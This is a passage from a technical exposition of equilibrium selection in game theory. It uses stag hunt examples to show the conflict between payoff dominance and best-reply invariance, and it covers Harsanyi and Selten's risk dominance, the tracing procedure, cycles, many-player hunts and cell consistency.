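| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | neither |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | b |

The a-equilibrium gives each hunter 4 − t and the b-equilibrium gives 2, so payoff dominance selects a when t is below 2 and b when t is above 2. At t = 2 the two tie, and payoff dominance excludes only the mixed equilibrium. At t = 1, hunting hares yields 2 whatever the partner does, so the game is a stag hunt with a safe action, like those Carlsson and van Damme study. The threshold is 2/3 in every row.

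Each unit of t lowers the behavioural part by half a unit, from 1.25 at the start to 0.25 at the tipping point. It is still positive there because it has to offset the strategic parts, which give b an advantage of 0.5.

A rule that satisfies payoff dominance must choose a when t is 1.99 and b when t is 2.01, although no hunter has any new reason to act differently. A best-reply invariant rule must choose the same equilibrium for every t. If it chooses b, it violates payoff dominance for every t below 2, including negative values, which are gifts. With a gift of 100 to each hunter whose partner plays a, the a-equilibrium gives each hunter 104, but the rule still selects b, which gives each of them 2. If it chooses a, it violates payoff dominance for every t above 2, and at t = 100 each hunter gets −96 instead of 2. Either choice can leave the hunters worse off than the other equilibrium would,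 by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Every pair of strict equilibria

The same construction works in any two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria. Name the actions so that both players choose a in one equilibrium and b in the other, and write u(a, a) and u(b, b) for a player's payoffs there. Add a constant β to that player's payoff whenever the other plays a. The player now prefers the a-equilibrium if

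u(a, a) + β > u(b, b).

Both players do better in the a-equilibrium when each player's β is large enough, and better in the b-equilibrium when each player's β is sufficiently negative. Their best replies are the same in either case.

The remaining candidate is the mixed equilibrium, where a player's payoff is an average of the payoffs from playing a against a and a against b. The second payoff is less than the player gets at the b-equilibrium, because that equilibrium is strict. A player who prefers the a-equilibrium to the b-equilibrium therefore also prefers it to the mixed one, and the same reasoning works with the actions exchanged. So whichever strict equilibrium payoff-dominates the other also payoff-dominates the mixed equilibrium, and the rule must select it.

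The conflict arises even in the battle of the sexes, where the players disagree about which strict equilibrium is better. Adding 3 to the second player's (his) payoff whenever the first player (she) insists gives them 3 and 4 if she insists and he yields, and 1 and 3 if he insists and she yields. Both then prefer the equilibrium in which she insists. If we instead add 3 to her payoff whenever he insists, both prefer the equilibrium in which he insists. A rule that respects both best-reply invariance and renaming must choose the mixed equilibrium in the original game and both altered games. In the first altered game, this gives the players 3/4 and 3, although the equilibrium they both prefer gives them 3 and 4.

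### What the constants stand for

Suppose each hunter who goes after the stag rides across his neighbour's field and ruins crops worth 3. The neighbour loses the crops whether he hunts stags or hares, so the loss gives him no reason to prefer one to the other. Neither hunter has a selfish reason to spare the other's field. If both go after the stag, each gains 4 from the hunt but loses 3 in crops, and both would have done better hunting hares.

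The crops still affect payoff dominance, which compares two outcomes in which the neighbour acts differently. A positive constant, such as the uncle's promise, works in the same way as a benefit.

Not every effect of one hunter on the other has this form. In the original stag hunt, a partner's switch from b to a raises a hunter's payoff by 4 if he plays a and by 1 if he plays b. The constant is the part of the effect that is the same in both cases. Subtracting 3 from both changes the effects to 1 and −2, so a hare hunter is now worse off when his partner hunts the stag.

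Economists call such side effects externalities, and the usual complaint is that people ignore them when they decide alone. Best-reply invariance requires a selection rule to ignore this component too, even though the rule selects a strategy for both hunters at once.

### Where the two axioms agree

Rescaling a player's own payoffs never causes the conflict, because it preserves payoff dominance. The two axioms are also compatible within the class of two-player, two-action games in which the players rank the two strict equilibria in opposite ways. Payoff dominance excludes neither strict equilibrium in these games, because each is one player's favorite of the three equilibria. A rule that picks the strict equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses, with a fixed choice for ties, therefore satisfies both axioms there. The conflict in the battle of the sexes arose because adding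 constants to the payoffs produced a game outside this class.

The most interesting exception is the class in which both players always receive the same payoff. Let this common payoff be A if both play a, D if both play b, B if only the row player plays a, and C if only the column player does. Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria, so A and D are each larger than B and C. The deviation losses are:

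- at the a-equilibrium, A − C for the row player and A − B for the column player
- at the b-equilibrium, D − B for the row player and D − C for the column player

If A is larger than D, then A − C exceeds D − C and A − B exceeds D − B. The product of the losses is therefore larger at the a-equilibrium, so the payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Each player's threshold fixes the ratio of that player's two losses, so the best replies alone determine which product is larger. If two common-payoff games of this size have the same best replies, the same equilibrium is better in both, and a rule that always selects the better equilibrium satisfies both axioms.

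The altered stag hunt is a common-payoff game, but the original is not, because a lone stag hunter gets 0 while his partner gets 3. *Long-run behavior of games with many players* gives a general method for converting symmetric two-action games into common-payoff games, which is to subtract each column's off-diagonal entry from both entries in that column. This leaves the two deviation losses on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the stag hunt, the diagonal entries become 4 − 3 = 1 and 2 − 0 = 2, the payoffs in the altered game.

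If the players' positions differ, we first rescale each player's payoffs so that the player's two deviation losses add up to 1. Adding constants that depend only on the opponent's action then turns the game into a common-payoff game, in which the a-equilibrium is better by 1 minus the sum of the two thresholds. Morris and Ui call a game a best-response potential game if it has the same best replies as some common-payoff game. Every two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria is one.

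### Common payoffs with more players

With more players or more actions, a rule can still choose the outcome with the highest common payoff. This outcome is an equilibrium because no player can improve on the maximum. The rule also satisfies payoff dominance, so the open question is whether it respects best-reply invariance.

A result of Monderer and Shapley, which van Damme reports, gives most of the answer. An exact potential is a single function on the outcomes whose change always equals the gain of whichever player switches actions. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game's exact potential is unique up to an added constant. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is an exact potential. Suppose one common-payoff game becomes another when constants that depend only on the opponents' actions are added to each player's payoffs. Both payoff functions are then exact potentials of the same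 game, so they differ only by a constant and have the same best outcome.

This covers games of any size, but best-reply invariance also links games that differ by more than opponent-dependent constants. Morris and Ui's three-action example shows that payoff differences can change by different multiples for different pairs of actions without affecting any best reply. The uniqueness of exact potentials does not settle those cases.

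The agreement between payoff dominance and risk dominance does break down with three players. Suppose that three people receive a common payoff that depends on how many of them play a:

| Number who play a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to everyone | 100 | 65 | 30 | 95 |

The game has two strict equilibria, one where everyone plays a and one where everyone plays b, and everyone is better off when all play b. To compare such equilibria in larger games, Harsanyi and Selten start from rough beliefs and let the players adjust to them. Each player first assumes that the other two will either both play a, with probability z, or both play b. Playing a instead of b gains 65 in the first case and loses 35 in the second, so a is better when z is above 0.35. The others treat every value of z as equally likely, so they expect this player to choose a with probability 0.65.

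If two opponents independently play a with probability 0.65 each, both play it with probability 0.4225. The expected advantage of playing a is then 0.4225 × 65 − 0.5775 × 35, or about 7.25, so all three players choose a. This is already an equilibrium, and risk dominance selects the outcome worth 95 over the one worth 100.

This game has the same best replies as a three-player stag hunt that van Damme analyses, in which a yields 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while b always yields x. Here x is 0.35. His formulas imply that risk dominance selects a for x up to about 0.38, but the potential is higher at a only for x below 1/3. He also reports that slight uncertainty about the payoffs leads players to the equilibrium with the higher potential, which here is b, the better choice for everyone in the common-payoff version. Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance can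 therefore disagree with the potential in three-player games, although the two agree in the two-player case.

### Ways out of the contradiction

Allowing a rule to select a set of equilibria instead of a single one does not by itself remove the contradiction. If the set must exclude payoff-dominated equilibria, it contains only a in the original stag hunt and only b in the altered one, so the two sets still differ. The contradiction disappears only if the rule may also select payoff-dominated equilibria, for instance both strict equilibria in both games. Van Damme considers a theory with several solutions coherent, since the context of play can then decide among them. Two strangers without such a context would still not know which equilibrium to play.

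Restricting the class of games can also avoid the conflict. The axioms are compatible on any class in which no two games have the same best replies but opposite payoff-dominant equilibria. Two-player, two-action games with common payoffs form such a class, as do the stag hunts with t below 2. The axioms conflict on any class that contains a game with two strict equilibria and every game made from it by adding opponent-dependent constants. Restricting the class means that the theory cannot cover ordinary situations. For example, a theory for common-payoff games does not apply to the original stag hunt.

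Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory gives up best-reply invariance instead. In a two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, it in effect selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one and the risk-dominant equilibrium otherwise. This rule respects own rescaling. It also satisfies a stronger condition, because it selects the same equilibrium in any two such games that have the same best replies, provided each player's ranking of the two strict equilibria is the same in both games. Weakening best-reply invariance to own rescaling therefore gives up more than is needed to avoid the contradiction.

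The weakness of this approach is that a small change in the game can cause a large change in payoffs. Suppose that only the row hunter has a field, and that his partner ruins crops worth t by going after the stag. At t = 1.99, the a-equilibrium gives the row hunter 2.01 and his partner 4, so it is better for both and the rule selects it. At t = 2.01, the row hunter would get only 1.99 there, which is less than 2, so neither equilibrium is better for both. The rule then uses risk dominance and selects b. A 0.02 increase in the value of the row hunter's crops therefore reduces his partner's payoff from 4 to 2.

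The remaining option is to weaken payoff dominance, which is less obviously right than it looks in the stag hunt. Carlsson and van Damme ask whether you would accept a bet that pays you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but accepting is a best reply only if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept. They believe many people would hesitate even if allowed to talk to the stranger first.

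A more modest rule would use payoff dominance only as a tie-breaker, when the products of deviation losses are equal. Even this violates best-reply invariance. If the players in the stag hunt get 1 each instead of 2 when both hunt hares, the deviation losses are 1 at both equilibria, and the tie-breaker selects a, which pays 4. Subtracting 4 whenever the partner plays a leaves the best replies unchanged but reduces the payoff at the a-equilibrium to 0, so the tie-breaker now selects b. These violations occur only at exact ties, however. Refining the measure of risk cannot remove the contradiction either if the measure still depends only on best replies. Lahiri (2026), in *Stochastic Dominance and Generalized Risk-Dominance for 2×2 Coordination Games*, widens risk dominance with a comparison to the uniform probability distribution, but offers this as only a partial resolution of the conflict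 between risk dominance and payoff dominance.

Another version of payoff dominance applies only to common-payoff games, where both players always receive the same payoff. This version is compatible with best-reply invariance in two-player, two-action games. Every such game with two strict equilibria has the same best replies as some common-payoff game, and the equilibrium with the higher payoff in that common-payoff game is risk-dominant in both games. A rule that satisfies both conditions must therefore select the risk-dominant equilibrium, unless the two equilibria tie. In the altered stag hunt, this is the b-equilibrium, which gives each hunter 2, while the other equilibrium gives each 1. Best-reply invariance then requires the same choice in the original game, where b still gives each hunter 2 but the other equilibrium gives each 4.

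## Risk dominance: what best-reply invariance selects

A rule that respects best-reply invariance can still choose any of the stag hunt's three equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten proved that, for two players with two actions each, adding two much less controversial axioms leaves only one way to compare two strict equilibria, which is to select the one with the larger product of the players' deviation losses. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which both players hunt hares.

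### Three axioms

Theorem 3.9.1 of their 1988 book concerns a relation between the two strict equilibria of a two-player, two-action game. As before, both players choose a in one equilibrium and b in the other. In each game, either one equilibrium dominates the other or the two tie. The relation must satisfy three axioms. The first two are isomorphism invariance and best-reply invariance, now applied to which equilibrium dominates rather than which one a rule selects. The third, payoff monotonicity, is new. It requires that if an equilibrium dominates or ties with the other, and one player's payoff at that equilibrium rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it dominates in the new game.

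The proof begins with best replies. Let q₁ be the probability of a at which the first player is indifferent between the two actions, and q₂ the same threshold for the second player. These two numbers determine all best replies, so the relation can depend on nothing else. We can therefore replace any game by a simpler one with the same thresholds:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 − q₁, 1 − q₂ | 0, 0 |
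| **b** | 0, 0 | q₁, q₂ |

Now suppose that q₁ + q₂ = 1. The payoffs are then (1 − q₁, q₁) at the a-equilibrium and (q₁, 1 − q₁) at the b-equilibrium. If we exchange both the players and the actions, we get the same table with the two equilibria swapped. By isomorphism invariance, neither equilibrium can dominate the other.

The remaining cases follow from monotonicity. If q₁ + q₂ is below 1, we can start from the tied game in which the first player's threshold is q₁ and the second player's is 1 − q₁. Raising the second player's payoff at the a-equilibrium increases that player's loss from leaving it, and a large enough increase lowers their threshold to q₂. The equilibria were tied before this change, so the a-equilibrium now dominates. If the sum is above 1, the same argument with the actions exchanged shows that the b-equilibrium dominates.

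In the stag hunt, both thresholds are 2/3. After we multiply all payoffs by 3, the tied game with thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 has payoffs 1 and 2 at the a-equilibrium and 2 and 1 at the b-equilibrium. Raising the second hunter's payoff at the b-equilibrium from 1 to 4 makes his deviation losses 2 and 4, so his threshold becomes 4/6, or 2/3. The new game has the same best replies as the stag hunt, and its b-equilibrium dominates by monotonicity.

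None of the three axioms is redundant. A criterion that selects the equilibrium with the *smaller* product of losses satisfies the first two but violates monotonicity. One that compares the first player's losses, and the second player's only if the first player's are equal, satisfies the last two but treats the players differently.

Without best-reply invariance, the remaining axioms would also allow a rule that applies payoff dominance first and risk dominance otherwise. The rule does not depend on names or units, and raising a player's payoff at an equilibrium can only help that equilibrium in either comparison. A supporter of payoff dominance can therefore accept the other two axioms, so the disagreement over the stag hunt is entirely about best-reply invariance.

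### Equivalent measures of risk

The proof yields a condition on thresholds: the a-equilibrium risk-dominates if q₁ + q₂ < 1. To see what this has to do with deviation losses, write dᵢ(a) and dᵢ(b) for player i's losses at the two equilibria. Player i's threshold is dᵢ(b)/(dᵢ(a) + dᵢ(b)). Substituting this into q₁ < 1 − q₂ and multiplying out the fractions gives

d₁(a) d₂(a) > d₁(b) d₂(b).

Van Damme describes a third form, based on areas. The axes of a unit square are the two players' probabilities of choosing a. In one corner region, each player's best reply is a, and in the opposite one it is b. These stability regions are rectangles with areas (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) and q₁q₂, so the first is larger exactly when q₁ + q₂ is below 1.

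| Stag hunt | a-equilibrium | b-equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Product of deviation losses | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Sum of the probabilities the hunters need to see | 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| Area of the stability region | 1/9 | 4/9 |

The remaining 4/9 of the square contains the beliefs at which the hunters' best replies differ.

In a symmetric game, a shortcut is to find a player's best reply when the other is equally likely to choose either action. A hunter with this belief expects 2 from a and 2.5 from b. In an asymmetric game, the shortcut can give a for one player and b for the other, so the product is still needed.

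### Bargaining and the Nash product

Payoff dominance is of no use when two people want different agreements, and risk dominance has its most natural application there. In a unanimity game, each player names an agreement, and everyone gets nothing unless all name the same one. Suppose two business partners choose between contracts A and B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

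Both contracts are strict equilibria. The first partner prefers A and the second prefers B, so neither contract payoff-dominates the other. Adding the partners' payoffs does not settle the choice either, because the result would depend on the units used for each partner's payoffs.

A partner who deviates alone loses the whole payoff, so the product of the deviation losses equals the product of the payoffs. This is 16 for A and 20 for B, so B risk-dominates A. Her threshold for naming A is 5/13 and his is 2/3, which add up to about 1.05. The comparison depends on the share of the payoff each would give up. She would lose three eighths of hers in moving from A to B, while he would lose half of his in moving from B to A.

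Nash's bargaining axioms select the agreement that maximises the product of the payoffs. Harsanyi and Selten call this Nash property "not an unintended by-product of our theory", in a passage that Carlsson and van Damme quote. With more than two agreements, the one with the largest product wins every pairwise comparison, and van Damme reports that the full 1988 theory selects it whenever it is unique. It cannot be payoff-dominated, because an agreement that gave everyone more would have a larger product. Risk dominance and payoff dominance therefore never disagree about the agreements in a unanimity game.

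In Nash's own bargaining model, each player states a demand and receives it if the two demands are compatible. *A note on the risk dominance of the Nash demand game* (Kamijo, 2023) applies the criterion to this model. The deviation losses are different here because a player who demands less than their share of an agreement still receives what they demand. Suppose she can demand 8 or 5 and he can demand 2 or 4, where only 8 and 4 are incompatible. At the agreement (8, 2), she would lose 3 by demanding 5 and he would lose 2 by demanding 4, so the product is 6. At (5, 4), she would lose 5 by demanding 8 and he would lose 2 by demanding 2, so the product is 10.

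These are the Nash products 16 and 20, each reduced by 10. In any comparison of two efficient pairs of demands, both Nash products are reduced by the same amount, one player's smaller demand times the other's, so their order stays the same.

The full theory goes beyond these pairwise comparisons and sometimes gives less familiar answers. Van Damme considers two people who divide one dollar, with payoffs measured in dollars, when one of them can instead take an outside option worth α. He reports that the theory gives that player √α or 1/2, whichever is larger. An outside option of 0.16 therefore leaves the player's share at 1/2, while one of 0.49 raises it to 0.7. In the second case, maximising the product of the gains over the outside option would give 0.745.

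### Money and risk aversion

The payoffs in all these calculations are utilities. An observer usually sees only money, and converting money into utility can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, give an example with these amounts for the row player:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 16 | 0 |
| **b** | 7 | 8 |

Players who care only about expected money get 8 on average from a and 7.5 from b against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either, so the a-equilibrium is risk-dominant. If their utility is the square root of the money, a gives an average utility of 2 and b about 2.74, so the b-equilibrium is risk-dominant instead.

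This doesn't contradict the theorem, since different utilities make a different game with different best replies. But it means we can't apply risk dominance without knowing how the players feel about risk. Payoff dominance needs much less information here, because both players prefer 16 to 8 whatever their attitude to risk.

Pease and Whitmeyer also give a condition that rules out such reversals. They call one action safer than another if every increase in risk aversion enlarges the set of beliefs at which a player prefers it. With two actions, one is safer when it yields no more than the other if each is the right choice, and no less if each is the wrong one. In the stag hunt, hunting hares yields 2 when it is the right choice and 3 when it is the wrong one, while hunting the stag yields 4 and 0. Hunting hares is therefore safer, so greater risk aversion leaves the b-equilibrium risk-dominant.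 Greater appetite for risk can reverse this, as raising every payoff to the third power did.

In a symmetric game, their condition always holds when the payoff at the risk-dominant equilibrium is no higher than at the other. Risk aversion can therefore create a conflict between payoff dominance and risk dominance, as it does in the example with 16 and 8, but it can't remove an existing one.

### Forming a prior

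In games with more players or actions, a player's best replies no longer reduce to a single threshold. Harsanyi and Selten therefore define risk dominance by a process of reasoning in which the players start out knowing that one of two equilibria is the solution, but not which one.

They first remove players who would do the same in both equilibria, and actions that are never best replies while the other players stay within the part of the game under comparison. They then construct the prior as in the three-player game with common payoffs. Each remaining player believes that the others all play the first equilibrium with probability z and otherwise all play the second, and chooses a best reply to that belief. The other players treat every value of z as equally likely, and the resulting probabilities of each player's actions form the prior.

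A hunter in the stag hunt plays a if z is above 2/3, so his partner expects a with probability 1/3. The partner's best reply is b. Both hunters reason this way, so both plan to play b, and these plans already form an equilibrium.

The process reaches an answer this quickly in every two-player, two-action game, unless there is a tie. The first player chooses a when z exceeds q₁, so the second expects a with probability 1 − q₁ and replies with a if 1 − q₁ > q₂, which is again the condition q₁ + q₂ < 1. The same condition determines the first player's reply to the second, so both choose the same equilibrium. In larger games, the best replies to the prior may not form an equilibrium, in which case the players have to revise them.

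### The tracing procedure

The tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975, makes this revision gradual. It uses a number t that rises from 0 to 1. In the problem for a given t, player i's payoff from an action is

t × (payoff against what the others now plan) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior).

At t = 0, only the prior matters, and each player typically has a single best reply. At t = 1, the players face the original game. The procedure starts from the best replies to the prior and follows a continuous path of equilibria, as t changes, to an equilibrium of the original game.

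The stag hunt shows how this works if we ignore the prior above and suppose instead that the first hunter is expected to play a with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.8. The first hunter's best reply to 0.8 is a, and the second's best reply to 0.5 is b, so they begin with a plan that would give the first hunter nothing.

As t grows, the first hunter puts more weight on his partner's plan to hunt hares. His action a yields 3.2(1 − t), because he gets 0 if his partner plays b. Action b yields 2.8(1 − t) + 2t. The two are equal at t = 1/6. The second hunter puts more weight on the first hunter's plan to go for the stag, and would switch to a at t = 1/3. The first hunter switches to b before then, and both plan to hunt hares for the rest of the path.

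| Prior for hunter 1 playing a | Prior for hunter 2 playing a | Hunter 1 would leave a at t = | Hunter 2 would leave b at t = | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.33 | both play b |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | both play a |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | no unique path |

In the last row, both hunters reach their switching points together, and the path branches towards all three equilibria. Harsanyi devised a logarithmic version of the procedure for such cases. It adds a small penalty that becomes infinite as the probability of any action approaches zero, so the players always mix and the path cannot jump. Letting the penalty shrink to nothing then leads to the mixed equilibrium in the last row. Van Damme reports that the original argument for this version had gaps, which Schanuel and colleagues closed in 1991. The simpler linear version works for almost all priors, and when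 it does, the two versions agree.

The linear procedure satisfies best-reply invariance. Maximising the payoff in the formula above amounts to choosing a best reply to a belief that gives weight t to the others' plans and 1 − t to the prior. The prior is also derived from best replies. Two games therefore have the same path if they have the same best replies to all beliefs, including beliefs in which opponents' choices are correlated.

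Following that path can take a very long time. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, prove that finding the equilibrium at its end is PSPACE-complete, even with two players. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Finding *some* equilibrium is in PPAD, a class that computer scientists believe is easier. It is quick to check that a proposed answer is an equilibrium, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it lies at the end of this path.

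The result concerns the worst case. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a modified version of the 1988 procedure to obtain a single prediction for each of 1,487 games, drawn from a collection in which one game has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. Methods for following the path are also still improving. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) extends both tracing procedures to games in which any number of players move in sequence.

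### Cycles

A rule has to pick one equilibrium from the whole list, while risk dominance compares two at a time. With three or more strict equilibria, the comparisons may go round in a circle. Consider a symmetric two-player game with these payoffs for the row player:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For each of the three actions, both players choosing it is a strict equilibrium. To compare equilibria 1 and 2, suppose the opponent chooses action 1 with probability p and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 then yields 1 + p, action 2 yields 2 − 2p and action 3 yields p. Action 3 is never a best reply to this opponent, so we can drop it, and action 1 is best when p is above 1/3. The two players' thresholds add up to 2/3, which is less than 1, so equilibrium 1 risk-dominates equilibrium 2. By the same calculation, 2 risk-dominates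 3, and 3 risk-dominates 1.

The cycle does not depend on the symmetry of the example. In the original game, replacing 1 by 2, 2 by 3 and 3 by 1 changes nothing, so a rule that ignores names cannot choose any of the three strict equilibria. If the payoff when both players choose 1 is 2.1 instead of 2, the symmetry disappears but the cycle remains. Payoff dominance would now select equilibrium 1. Risk dominance still selects none, because each equilibrium is risk-dominated by another, and equilibrium 1 by equilibrium 3.

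Two later proposals avoid such cycles. Güth and Kalkofen give each equilibrium a numerical resistance against each alternative and compare these numbers. Harsanyi's 1995 theory compares all equilibria at once.

### More than two hunters

With three or more players, even a comparison between two equilibria depends on how one extends the idea of risk. The three-player stag hunt in which hares always pay x extends to any number n of hunters, with the stag still paying 1 if all of them hunt it and 0 otherwise. Carlsson and van Damme work out several criteria for games of this kind. Each recommends the stag when x is below a cutoff:

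| Hunters | Product of deviation losses | Risk dominance | Slight payoff uncertainty | Resistance dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

If ten hunters can get 0.15 from hares, the first two criteria recommend the stag and the last two recommend hares.

The criteria differ in what a hunter believes about the combination of the others' choices. Under risk dominance, the prior has each of the others hunt the stag independently with probability 1 − x, so all of them do so with probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. The cutoff is the x that solves (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x. In the global-games approach, which selects an equilibrium by adding slight uncertainty about payoffs, a hunter at the cutoff considers every number of stag hunters among the others equally likely, so all n − 1 hunt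 the stag with probability 1/n. Under resistance dominance, each of the others in effect chooses by tossing a fair coin.

Comparing the products of deviation losses selects the same equilibrium for any number of hunters n. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 − x by leaving the stag equilibrium and x by leaving the hare equilibrium, and neither amount depends on n. Carlsson and van Damme find it counterintuitive that a hunt that needs ten people should be treated as no riskier than one that needs two. Güth, who had proposed selecting by this product, also recognised the problem.

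The prior behind risk dominance is open to a similar complaint, because a hunter first treats the others' choices as perfectly correlated, then as independent. Güth suggested starting with a separate, independent probability for each opponent. With three hunters, this change alone lowers the cutoff from about 0.38 to about 0.21.

The three axioms cannot decide between these answers by the argument used for two players. That proof started from a tied game, and it established the tie by exchanging the two equilibria. With three hunters, no such game can be reached from the stag hunt. A hunter prefers hares when exactly one of the others goes for the stag. If we exchange the names of the actions for everyone, he prefers the stag in that situation, so the exchange never gives back the same game. Monotonicity does not affect this preference, because it changes payoffs only when all the hunters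 act alike, and best-reply invariance does not affect it either. All four columns of the table use only best replies, so they all satisfy best-reply invariance.

### Selten's extension

*An Axiomatic Theory of a Risk Dominance Measure for Bipolar Games* (Selten 1993, published as a journal article in 1995) extends the characterisation to bipolar games with linear incentives, using eleven axioms instead of three. In a bipolar game, each player has two actions, and there are two strict equilibria that differ in every player's action. Incentives are linear if the difference between a player's payoffs from the two actions depends linearly on the probabilities of the other players' actions.

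Selten's measure takes the logarithm of each player's ratio of deviation losses. In the contract example, her ratio is 8/5 and his is 2/4, with logarithms of about 0.47 and −0.69. Their sum is negative, so the measure selects B, as does comparing the products 16 and 20. In larger games, the measure is a weighted average of these logarithms. The weights reflect how strongly each player's choice affects the others' incentives, so a player with little influence should count for less. Van Damme notes that the measure agrees with risk dominance in two-player, two-action games but need not in larger ones.

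Linear incentives remove the difficulty about combinations of choices. If three hunters each get k/3 from the stag when k of them take part, a hunter needs to know only how many of the others to expect on average, not whether their choices are correlated. All four criteria in the table then give a cutoff of 2/3, and so does Selten's measure, because every hunter has the same ratio of losses. Selten's theorem does not cover a hunt with three or more hunters that fails unless everyone takes part, because if the others choose independently, a hunter's incentives depend on the product of their probabilities of taking part.

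## Solving a game piece by piece: subgame, truncation and cell consistency

In the earlier examples, the hunters and business partners choose once, at the same time. Many games unfold in stages, and a common way to solve them is to start from the end. In an example from Van Damme, $1 lies on a table. The first player can take it, which ends the game, or leave it. If she leaves it, the amount doubles, and the second player can take $2 or leave it. If he leaves it, the amount doubles again and she can take $4. If she leaves that too, each player gets $3.

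At her last decision she takes the $4, because it is more than $3. We can therefore replace this decision with its payoffs, 4 for her and 0 for him. He then compares $2 with nothing and takes the $2. Replacing his decision with its payoffs, 0 for her and 2 for him, leaves her a choice between $1 now and nothing later, so she takes the $1. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Each step in this game involves one player with one best action, so it needs no selection rule. When a later stage has several equilibria, the rule has to choose one before anyone can work out the earlier stages. A subgame starts at a point where the player who moves knows everything that has happened, and it includes everything that can follow. Subgame consistency requires the rule to choose the same strategies in a subgame as it would if the subgame were the whole game. Truncation consistency requires the rule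 to choose the same strategies in the rest of the game when the subgame is replaced by the payoffs of its solution.

Suppose that before the stag hunt the row hunter can sell his spear for 3.5. If he sells, his partner hunts hares alone and gets 3. Subgame consistency means that the offer for the spear does not affect what a selection rule chooses in the hunt. Truncation consistency means that the hunt affects the decision to sell only through its value. The hunter therefore keeps the spear if the rule chooses a in the hunt, which is then worth 4 to him, and sells it if the rule chooses b, which makes the hunt worth 2.

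Both axioms follow from the postulate that a recommendation depends only on a game's structure, since a stag hunt has the same structure whether or not somebody has just refused to sell a spear. This is odd in the dollar game, where the second player gets to decide only if the first has left the dollar. The theory says a rational player never does that, yet the second player must still expect the first to be perfectly rational at her next turn.

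### Agents, mistakes and cells

Harsanyi and Selten extended these axioms to games in which nobody moves first. They divide each player into agents, one for each situation in which the player may have to decide. The standard form of a game lists the agents, their actions and payoffs, and which agents belong to the same player. It lies between the extensive form, which records the order of moves, and the normal form, which records only complete plans. With separate agents, we can treat the agents who decide within a subgame as a group. According to van Damme, Harsanyi and Selten kept track of which agents belong to which player because they wanted each player's agents to have the same expectations about the opponents.

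Let C be a group of agents, s their strategies and t the strategies of everyone else. The group is a cell if, for every player i with an agent in C,

uᵢ(s, t) = αᵢ(t) vᵢ(s) + βᵢ(t), with αᵢ(t) > 0.

Here vᵢ is player i's payoff in a game among the members of C alone, which Harsanyi and Selten obtain by letting every outsider choose each action with equal probability. Outsiders can change only the units and the zero point of a member's payoffs. For example, if a third person decides whether to double what the two hunters catch, the hunters form a cell.

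Cell consistency requires the rule to give the members of a cell the strategies it would choose for them in their own game. Truncation consistency requires the rule to give the agents outside the cell the strategies it would choose for them in the game that remains once the members' strategies are fixed. If two cells overlap, the agents they share also form a cell, so the smallest cells never overlap and we can solve each separately.

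A subgame need not be a cell. In the game where a player can leave with 2 before a battle of the sexes, leaving makes α zero, because what the agents in the battle would have done then affects no one's payoff. Harsanyi and Selten therefore assume that every agent may choose any action by mistake, with the same tiny probability for each action. If that probability is 1%, a player who intends to leave still stays 1% of the time, so her expected payoff is 0.01 times her payoff in the battle, plus 1.98. If she intends to stay, it is 0.99 times her payoff in the battle, plus 0.02. The factor α is positive in both cases, so the battle is now a cell. Harsanyi and Selten solve the game with mistakes and then let the probability of a mistake shrink to zero.

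The exact definition of a cell matters for the dispute over best-reply invariance. Mitzkewitz (2018), in *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*, describes a cell more loosely, as a group whose strategic situation does not depend on outsiders, so that it is closed with respect to best replies. Suppose a landlord decides whether each hunter must pay 3 whenever his neighbour goes after the stag, and her own payoff depends only on her decision. The charge never changes a hunter's best reply, so the hunters would be a cell under this looser definition, and the rule would have to give them the same actions whether or not the landlord prefers to impose the charge.

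The landlord is a cell by herself, so truncation consistency lets us fix her at the decision she prefers. This leaves the original stag hunt if she dislikes the charge and the altered one if she likes it. Under the looser definition, the rule would therefore have to choose the same equilibrium in both games, which would violate payoff dominance. We can connect any two games with the same best replies in this way, so the looser definition would make consistency require best-reply invariance. The 1988 definition avoids this because a charge that depends on the neighbour's action is not a rescaling of a hunter's own payoffs, so the hunters are not a cell.

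### A second conflict with payoff dominance

Even with the narrower definition, payoff dominance conflicts with solving a game piece by piece. In an example from van Damme, player 3 can stop, which gives all three players 1, or let players 1 and 2 each choose between a and b:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

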